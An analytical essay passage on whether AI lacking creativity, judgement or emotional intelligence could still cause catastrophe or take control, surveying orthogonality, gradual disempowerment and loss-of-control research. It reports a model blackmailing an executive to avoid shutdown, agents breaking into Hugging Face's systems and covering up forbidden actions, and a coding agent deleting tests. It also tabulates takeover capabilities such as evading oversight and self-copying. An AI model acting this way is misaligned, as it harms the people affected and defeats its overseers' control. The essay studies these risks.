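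The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such an intelligent machine could not rise above its interest in paperclips. He answered that if it did, its goal must have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal came along, rather than simply making paperclips. This is true by definition, but it doesn't show which kind of goal a real AI would have. He admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because he assumes that a machine can have a simple, stable goal.

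The argument works best for an agent with one clearly defined goal, which people don't have. Häggström thinks humans are flexible about their goals partly because they are confused about what they want. The closest human equivalent he can find to the paperclip maker is an addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. Language models seem more like ordinary people, since no line of code specifies their final goal. A model that valued both honesty and its users' approval might decide on reflection to care less about approval, or less about honesty. Reflection could therefore change its goals, possibly for the worse, without any moral truth to guide it.

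Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubts that a very intelligent AI would be single-minded. He used people's subjective rankings to compare animals, people, organisations and machine learning models, and found that the more intelligent ones tended to be less coherent, meaning less consistent in pursuing a goal. However, humans may look less coherent than ants partly because they do many more things. Even if he is right, an incoherent AI could still do harm, though it would be less likely to do so by relentlessly pursuing one bad goal.

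Häggström adopts the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's way of picturing these possibilities, in which an AI's goals shift as it reflects, until they settle. The goals could settle almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, whereas every AI's goals would settle in the same place if reflection always leads to moral truth. There might instead be a limited number of places to settle, some good for people and others terrible, and developers would then have to make sure that an AI started close enough to a good one.

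### If there are moral truths

Häggström concedes that his reply fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent that knows them will act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. If it holds, the paperclip maker would presumably stop making paperclips.

Perhaps an AI could discover moral truths, if there are any. Nobody can discover them by looking at physical objects, but the same is true of mathematical truths, and an AI would have to know a lot of mathematics to take over the world. It is less likely that the AI would act on the moral truths it discovered. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 56% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Only 35% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that moral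 judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. Many internalists also think a stronger desire can outweigh this motivation.

Someone who thought each of the three conditions was 60% likely, independently of the others, would give only a 22% chance that all of them hold. Häggström likewise argues that the possibility that moral truth would restrain an AI lowers the risk but does not remove it. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at very roughly 10%.

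An AI that acted on moral truth might also harm people. If the best outcome is the one that contains the most pleasure, an AI that knew this would have reason to turn all the matter it could reach, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. Bostrom discussed this in his 2014 book and suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and almost everything else would go towards maximising pleasure. Müller and Cannon also accept that a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction was ethically best, though they don't advocate it. Less drastically, an AI with excellent moral judgement might take control because it thought people were governing badly, which would still be a takeover if they objected.

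### Where the exchange stands

Clearer wording can remove most of the ambiguity in the original argument. Armstrong's *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* proposes "efficiency" or instrumental rationality as a better term than "intelligence" in the orthogonality thesis. The first premise would then have to be that AI extremely efficient at achieving goals in the real world is a realistic prospect and could escape human control. That premise doesn't require the AI to be intelligent in every human sense.

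The reworded argument also uses "could" rather than "would". When the two philosophers invited comments on their paper in a forum post, *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, one reader pointed out that most people who worry about existential risk do not think superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control. A risk is only a possibility, so the weaker premise is enough. Neither change shows how large the risk is, and Thorstad's criticism of the step from useful power to catastrophe applies equally to the new version.

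Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, accepts the division between intelligence, the ability to pursue a goal, and the ability to judge whether to pursue it at all, which the paper calls wisdom. Suppose someone tells a coding agent to clean up a project, and it deletes the tests. The project looks tidier, but its programmers can no longer tell when something breaks. The agent was intelligent enough to carry out the instruction but lacked the wisdom to see that it should leave the tests alone.

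Chang rejects the view that a sufficiently intelligent system would also be wise. Chang argues partly that this view contradicts the orthogonality thesis, but that argument assumes the point in dispute. A better reason is that models still flatter their users and use tools unsafely even though they have become far more capable. Chang therefore wants developers to build wisdom in as a separate layer, which would check a plan's time horizon, whom it affects and whether anyone could undo the damage. The evidence suggests that wisdom doesn't come automatically with present levels of intelligence, but it doesn't show whether more intelligent systems would become wise.

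### Knowing what people want and caring about it

Like Thierry, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system that tackles climate change by getting rid of people. Mitchell thinks such stories misunderstand intelligence, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*. A superintelligent system, by Bostrom's definition, would far surpass people in wisdom and social skills, yet the one in the story lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted this solution.

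Melanie Mitchell, also a computer scientist, thinks that emotions, desires and a sense of self are closely tied to the rest of human intelligence. She thinks a generally intelligent machine's goals would also develop along with its other abilities, through being part of human society. In her view, general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgement, and these would restrain the machine. She says she can't prove this. Mind Matters (2022) quotes her later column on how hard it is to write down what people want from an AI. For example, they usually want it to tell the truth, but not when that would invade someone's privacy or be needlessly insulting.

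Yudkowsky and Soares agree with her about common sense. On If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI that was good enough at predicting the world would know exactly what its operators meant. It would not carry on blindly with a task, like a runaway lawnmower, without realising that people would object. They worry that it would not care. They also don't think anybody would have to give it a harmful goal, because they expect training to produce strange goals that nobody asked for.

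This answers only half of Mitchell's argument, because she thinks the intelligence needed to know what is wrong also brings caring about it. In people, knowing and caring often go together, but research on psychopathy shows that they don't always. A language model can also identify an action as wrong and take it anyway. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the reasoning of a model that was assigned the goal of serving American interests and resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's test. The model recognised that using the executive's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then argued that the stakes were high and that it could not serve America if the company shut it down.

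Mitchell could reply that a model that reasons like this is not yet generally intelligent. But, as with Braga and Logan's definition of intelligence, refusing to call the model intelligent would not make it less capable.

### Does finding what is relevant require values?

Heylighen has a more technical reason for thinking that intelligence needs values. It starts from the frame problem, the difficulty of picking out what is relevant without examining everything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem in 1984 with a robot that has to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers then build a robot that works out all the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off while this second robot is still working through irrelevant consequences, such as whether moving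 the wagon will change the colour of the walls.

As in the search for a mathematical proof, the possibilities multiply too fast for computing power to keep up. By Heylighen's count, a chess game of 60 turns has 30^60, or about 4 × 10^88, possible sequences, and a 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could be written in 10^2000 ways. He thinks living things cope because their values direct their attention. An animal notices a snake without first building a neutral model of the whole forest and evaluating it.

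In his view, language models avoid the problem in a similar way. They learn from human writing which continuations are plausible, and since authors mostly write things their readers find acceptable, the models pick up values along with facts. If a model completes the sentence "Killing innocent people is ...", it is much more likely to choose "morally wrong" than "a type of motor sport". If someone asks it to design a system that makes as many paperclips as possible, it will not suggest using human flesh. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models, because their knowledge and values are not separate.

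A machine that cared only about paperclips would lack these filters, and Heylighen thinks it would be paralysed before it could exterminate anyone. To remove every obstacle to its plans, it would have to consider hurricanes, termites, nesting birds, software bugs and endless other possibilities. It would also have to consider how its solutions affected one another, since metal beams, for example, keep out termites but rust.

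Chess is an awkward example for this argument, because chess programs pursue a single goal and still beat every human player. Like Deep Blue, they examine only a tiny share of those 10^88 sequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It learned which moves to consider by finding which ones led to wins, so it got its filters from one final goal, without any other values.

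Heylighen says that such shortcuts tend to depend on the type of problem, and a chessboard is much simpler than the real world. This makes the single-minded machine's task harder, but not impossible. People and governments cannot list every obstacle to their plans either, so they deal with the likely ones and react to the rest as they come up. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would only have to do this better than its opponents.

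The argument also relies on a very broad meaning of "values". Heylighen defines them as systematic preferences, which include any standard an agent uses to rank one option above another. An agent probably needs values in this sense to find what is relevant, but those values don't have to be good. A burglar, for example, can be excellent at noticing what is relevant to burglary, such as dark houses, open windows and the absence of dogs.

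Language models get their sense of relevance from people, but they can pick up bad motives from human writing as well as good ones. Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why Claude resorted to blackmail. Its safety training had mostly covered ordinary conversations, so they think that when it had to act as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. Even Heylighen allows one exception to his claim about human flesh, since a model might have read discussions of the paperclip story.

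Heylighen is right that today's language models have no single overriding goal. But developers also train them by rewarding results, and Kutasov and colleagues report that AI companies have greatly expanded this kind of training. Heylighen also warns that strong pressure to maximise one measure leads a system to exploit loopholes. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems spent days looking for loopholes without being paralysed by the number of possibilities.

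### How well do trained values hold?

If an AI gets its good values from training, people need to know whether those values hold in situations that the training did not cover. Kutasov and colleagues studied this at Anthropic with three tests in which a model can serve its assigned goal by doing something wrong, namely blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 gave in to the temptation in 22% of runs on average. They then gave it different kinds of extra training:

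| Extra training material | Amount (millions of tokens) | Runs with misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 | 15% |
| Similar examples with more ethical reasoning | about 30 | about 3% |
| A larger set of examples with ethical reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped only a little on their own, but a lot when they included good reasons. The advice was the most efficient material, even though it resembled the tests least. In the advice, a user faces the dilemma and the model only talks about it, whereas in the tests the model has to act.

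Training a model on temptations like those in the tests improved its test results, but not its results in separate automated audits for other kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A good test score may therefore show only that the developers trained the model for that test.

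These results give Müller and Cannon some support, because teaching a model to reason about ethics changed its behaviour in situations it had not trained for. But intelligence alone was not enough. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice, then revised it to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that revision, the training reduced misbehaviour only to 19%. The model could already give good advice when it had the constitution to consult, but it needed further training before it acted on the same principles.

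Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In the blackmail test, the retrained model rejected a harmful means to its goal but did not reject the goal. It considered using the affair for blackmail, decided that serving American interests did not justify it, and accepted that the company was entitled to shut it down. Müller and Cannon expect more than this of general intelligence, but rejecting harmful means might be enough to prevent a takeover if the AI would seek power only as a means to something else.

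Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

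This doesn't contradict the May results, which came mostly from smaller and older models on a limited set of tests. Kutasov and colleagues had warned that they could not rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. They also did not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

It is also getting harder to tell why a model behaves well. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reports that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model can decide what to do without writing out its reasoning, the ethical reasoning it does write is weaker evidence of why it acted as it did or what it would do next time.

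## Could AI without these qualities still take control from people?

A machine does not have to reason well, about ethics or anything else, to do great harm. The 1918 influenza virus could not think, and it killed tens of millions of people. But it did not take control of anything, and governments continued to make the decisions.

Discussions of AI risk often treat three different outcomes as one. In a takeover by an agent, one or more AI systems try to gain lasting control and succeed. In a gradual loss of control, people hand over one decision after another until they can't take them back, even though no system was trying to get those decisions. In a catastrophe with nobody in control, machines help cause a disaster such as a nuclear war, and neither they nor people direct what follows. Any of the three could lead to human extinction, but each could also happen without it.

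The usual term, "loss of control", does little to distinguish these outcomes. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of it, either in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report separates active loss of control, in which the systems undermine human control, from passive loss, in which people rely on them too much.

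In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it. If trading programs crash the stock market, people who were about to retire lose some control over their lives, but the programs don't gain any. The definition is very broad, since a flood could have the same effect, and Chin and colleagues accept that such losses have been possible for a long time. Its advantage is that it separates the question of who lost control from the question of who, if anybody, gained it.

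### Machines that people trust too far

A catastrophe in which nobody is in control requires the least ability from a machine. In a 2017 article for Communications of the ACM, Alan Bundy argued that the dangers of AI come from machines that are "too dumb, not too smart". People see a program beat everyone at Go, assume it must be good at other things too, and give it work it cannot do. He thought most of the resulting mistakes would threaten individuals rather than humanity, unless someone was foolish enough to let a limited machine use weapons of mass destruction by itself.

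Bundy's example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller proposed in 1983. Satellites would detect a Soviet missile launch, and X-ray lasers would destroy the missiles before they reached orbit. The system would have only seconds to act, so nobody could check whether the attack was real. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that a false alarm would probably start the war that the system was supposed to prevent. A moonrise and a flock of geese had set off earlier warning systems, but people were there to overrule them.

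Suppose a warning system raises one false alarm a year and the officers on duty correctly dismiss 99 out of 100. A mistaken launch would happen about once a century. If the system launched automatically, without the officers, a mistaken launch would probably happen within a year or two. The system could cause this disaster without creativity, judgement or emotional intelligence, and its lack of judgement makes the disaster likely.

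Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues agree in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (Noema, 2023) that flawed AI is more likely than superintelligent AI to kill large numbers of people by accident. They also point out that less intelligent species have wiped out more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, about 370 million years ago, plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere, which probably helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species.

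Bundy had in mind programs such as Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which could each do only one thing. Current AI models can do many things, which may make it harder to notice what they are bad at. People still trust machines too readily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong one if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. Relying on a machine can also erode the skill needed to check it. After several months of working with AI, clinicians in one study were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

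Even if these risks come from careless people and better habits would prevent them, we would still have to study how the disasters could happen to know which failings to fix. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that if every harmful use of technology counts as a human failing, it is trivially true that fixing human failings would prevent the harm.

Peter Denning fears networks of limited machines partly because they may miss the unstated context of an instruction, and SciTechDaily reports that he thinks it may be impossible to align them reliably with human goals. The break-in at Hugging Face supports part of his concern, since agents that were not superintelligent together did something nobody had asked for. But several of them knew they were probably not allowed to do it, so they had understood the context well enough. The case seems to fit better with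 Müller and Cannon's view that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage.

### Handing over control a piece at a time

A gradual loss of control could begin with ordinary decisions to use whatever is cheaper. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and because they could not run without people. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of output, so businesses mostly have to employ people and sell to them. Dictatorships also need people to work, pay taxes and serve as soldiers.

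People could lose control to AI even if no AI wanted power. If machines did most of the work, workers would no longer receive most of the income. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies could spend their profits on shifting laws and public opinion in favour of more automation. A firm that insisted on human oversight would lose business to firms that didn't.

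Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people can be richer than before but decide far less of what happens. For example, if the economy grew tenfold while the share that people direct fell from all of it to a fifth, they would have twice as much as before. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet their basic needs.

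If people lost control through a process that no AI had planned, machines would in one respect need broader abilities than a takeover requires. Kulveit and colleagues assume machines that can compete with people at almost everything, including decision-making, art and companionship. Those call for judgement, creativity and emotional intelligence, at least in the performance sense. An AI could seize power by hacking without being a good companion, but machines would have to replace nurses and friends as well as programmers before the economy no longer needed people.

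The popular articles about jobs are therefore more relevant to gradual disempowerment than to takeover. If those articles are right that jobs requiring these qualities are safe, the economy will still need people, who will keep some bargaining power. But a machine that is cheap enough can replace a person even if it does the job less well. Kulveit and colleagues note that people already use AI for stories and pictures because it costs little and suits their individual tastes, even where the best humans do better. Some AI companions, chatbots designed for emotional conversation, have tens of millions of users.

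Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Decisive risks involve an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence wiping out humanity to make paperclips. Accumulative risks come from smaller disruptions that weaken society until something triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. These disruptions might include disinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and unemployment.

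Suppose a country can survive a crisis unless its banks, courts, power grid and news media all fail at once. If each has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, all four fail in one crisis out of 10,000. If years of smaller troubles, none of them catastrophic, raise each chance to 50%, all four fail in one crisis out of 16. The country might then not survive a crisis no worse than many it has survived before.

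Kasirzadeh distinguishes disasters by how they happen, not by who is in charge afterwards. Her accumulative scenario ends in collapse, with neither people nor machines in control. It requires less skill than Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, because disinformation can be crude and a surveillance system can do harm by making mistakes.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both scenarios leave out people who fight back. They include many feedback loops that speed up the decline but none that slow it, although people have organised against technologies in the past and changed how they were used. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect the companies that profit from automation to use their wealth to overcome it. Neither side can show whether the resistance or the companies would be stronger. Jedlička also thinks that people who expect AI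 to transform society might cause an upheaval before it does, just as bank customers can ruin a sound bank by rushing to withdraw their money.

### What would a machine have to be able to do?

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that studies national security, led a project on whether AI could kill everyone, which he describes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team concluded that setting off all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. A combination of diseases might come close to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A few hundred megatons of certain very powerful greenhouse gases would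 make the planet uninhabitable, if an AI could get them produced in secret.

According to Vermeer, none of these scenarios could happen by accident. An AI would need to aim for extinction, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after society had collapsed. The first condition assumes that extinction would have to be deliberate, so it excludes extinction as a side effect. The Devonian plants had no objective, and neither would an economy that gradually used up the land and energy people live on.

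Extinction is also a much stricter test than takeover, since a ruler usually wants subjects, or at least has no need to kill everyone. A comment under *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI that already controlled the population could easily cause extinction and take as long as it needed. If so, gaining control would be harder than causing extinction afterwards.

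The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven capabilities relevant to active loss of control: acting on long plans, deception, working out what people think, awareness of its own situation, evading oversight, persuasion, and copying and adapting itself. It defines them entirely by what a system does, so they are qualities in the performance sense. It adds that a system must tend to use these capabilities harmfully, and that people must have deployed it where it can do damage. Deployment also affects which skills a system needs, since one that already has permission to run a power grid doesn't need to be able to break into it.

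In February 2026 the report judged that AI agents could not yet work on their own for long enough. That judgement looks out of date now that the agents have worked for days against Hugging Face. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still said current capabilities were insufficient for loss of control, but it cited the February report for this.

Richards and colleagues list checkpoints, stages at which people could see the danger coming and stop it. A superintelligence that wanted to do without people would first need fully automated mines, power plants, chip factories and shipping. To kill people directly it would need control of weapons, and to get others to do the work it would have to manipulate them. The three lists overlap, and most of the items on them resemble a human quality that something else might replace:

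| Capability | Human quality it resembles | What might replace that quality |
|---|---|---|
| Having extinction as a goal | None of the three, since it is a motive | A person who gives the machine the goal |
| Making and carrying out long plans | Judgement and some creativity | Many copies trying different things, or a human planner |
| Knowing its own situation, such as whether it is in a test | Judgement | Leaked information, or overseers who rarely test |
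| Working out what people believe and want | Emotional intelligence | Records of what they have said and done |
| Persuading or deceiving people | Emotional intelligence | Speed, a large number of claims or targets, or money |
| Evading oversight | Creativity | Automated search for loopholes, or acting too fast for people to follow |
| Copying itself to other computers | None of the three | Nothing, since copying is easier for software than for people |
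| Controlling weapons or industry | Creativity to break in, or emotional intelligence to talk its way in | People who hand over control for their own reasons |
| Keeping going without people | Judgement and practical skill | Robots and factories that people have already automated |

Some of these replacements have already worked on a small scale. In the persuasion experiments, AI out-argued expert debaters mainly by making more claims, and Deep Blue used search where Kasparov used intuition. Other replacements depend on what people build. In 2023, Richards and colleagues took comfort from the slow progress of robotics, but RAND has since warned that there may eventually be millions of robots that a software update could turn into adversaries. People would have bought those robots for ordinary reasons and might not notice they had passed a checkpoint.

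*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* doubts that people could stop a superintelligence at any of the later checkpoints, because it could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. But this argument relies on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes outstanding social skills and planning ability. The checkpoints are much better protection against a machine that lacks those abilities.

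Richards and colleagues' own argument has a similar weakness. They think a superintelligence would protect people because it would depend on them for power and chips, as people depend on plants for oxygen. A machine with poor judgement might not realise this in time. Its mistake could be fatal to both people and the machine, leaving neither in control.

### Strong in some ways and weak in others

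In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. A squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it isn't smarter than people. Kelly thinks engineers must always trade one ability off against another, so no single machine will do everything better than people. He expects AI to produce many kinds of strange minds rather than one superior mind.

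Kelly's claim about trade-offs has not held up very well, because language models have improved at mathematics, programming and persuasion at the same time. He is right that machines are better at some things than others, but a machine doesn't have to be better than people at everything to defeat them. His list of possible minds includes two that sound as if they could do harm: one that makes many exact copies of itself, and a "global supermind" composed of millions of dumb minds.

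How much a weakness matters depends on whether the AI can work around it. Suppose a plan has seven steps, each using a different ability and each with a 90% chance of success. The whole plan then has a 48% chance. If the AI is weak in one of those abilities and has only a 10% chance at that step, the plan's chance falls to about 5%, and it would be only 10% even if the other six steps were certain to succeed. But if the AI can replace that step with one it is good at, such as stealing a password instead of talking someone into revealing it, the weakness may hardly matter.

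People would also adapt once they noticed the threat. Chin and colleagues say that anyone who wants to stay in control needs "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics for having enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in the way. A thermostat connected only to a heater, for example, can't deal with a heatwave. An AI that was superb at hacking and bad at everything else could do enormous damage on the first day. But by the second week, people might have disconnected their most important computers and gone back to paper, and the AI would have no good response.

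Adapting does not always require thought, however. Bacteria have evolved resistance to drugs that clever people designed to kill them. They reproduce in huge numbers and mutate at random, and those that survive a drug pass on their resistance. A large population of AI agents could adapt in a similar way, by trying many things and repeating whatever worked. This would work better for hacking than for politics, where a failed attempt can warn everyone else, whereas detection harms bacteria only if doctors have another drug.

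An AI with uneven abilities has its best chance of taking control when it can win quickly or stay hidden. To keep control, it would have to deal with strikes, sabotage, shortages and rivals for years, and many of these problems would be new. A lasting takeover therefore requires much more judgement, or a very good replacement for it, than a one-off catastrophe does.

### What is left if the sceptics are right?

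If machines lack the three qualities only in the inner sense, all three outcomes remain possible, because the listed capabilities all concern what a machine does. Suppose the sceptics are also right that machines will never perform well enough at tasks that call for creativity, judgement or emotional intelligence.

An AI agent without these qualities would be unlikely to take control, but it might still succeed by working fast, running many copies of itself and searching through many options, if people were slow to react. Human helpers could supply more of what it lacked. But if a general or a company director supplied the goal, the plan and the judgement, and used the AI as a weapon, people would have good reason to fear a takeover by that person rather than by the AI.

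Full gradual disempowerment would also be unlikely, because the economy would still need people for the work that machines did badly. But people could still lose control of some decisions, such as those about loans, medical treatment or policing. They could hand these to machines because it was cheap and convenient, even if the machines decided badly, and then lose the skill to take the work back. This would be a takeover if the systems obstructed every attempt to replace them, even if they had never planned to take control, but not if people had lost control only because nobody remembered how to do the work.

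A catastrophe with nobody in control would still be possible, and poor judgement would make it more likely. It could kill more people than a takeover, but no AI would gain lasting control. Different precautions would also help against each. An officer with the authority to overrule a warning system is good protection against a false alarm caused by a flock of geese, but much weaker protection against an AI that can deceive the officer.
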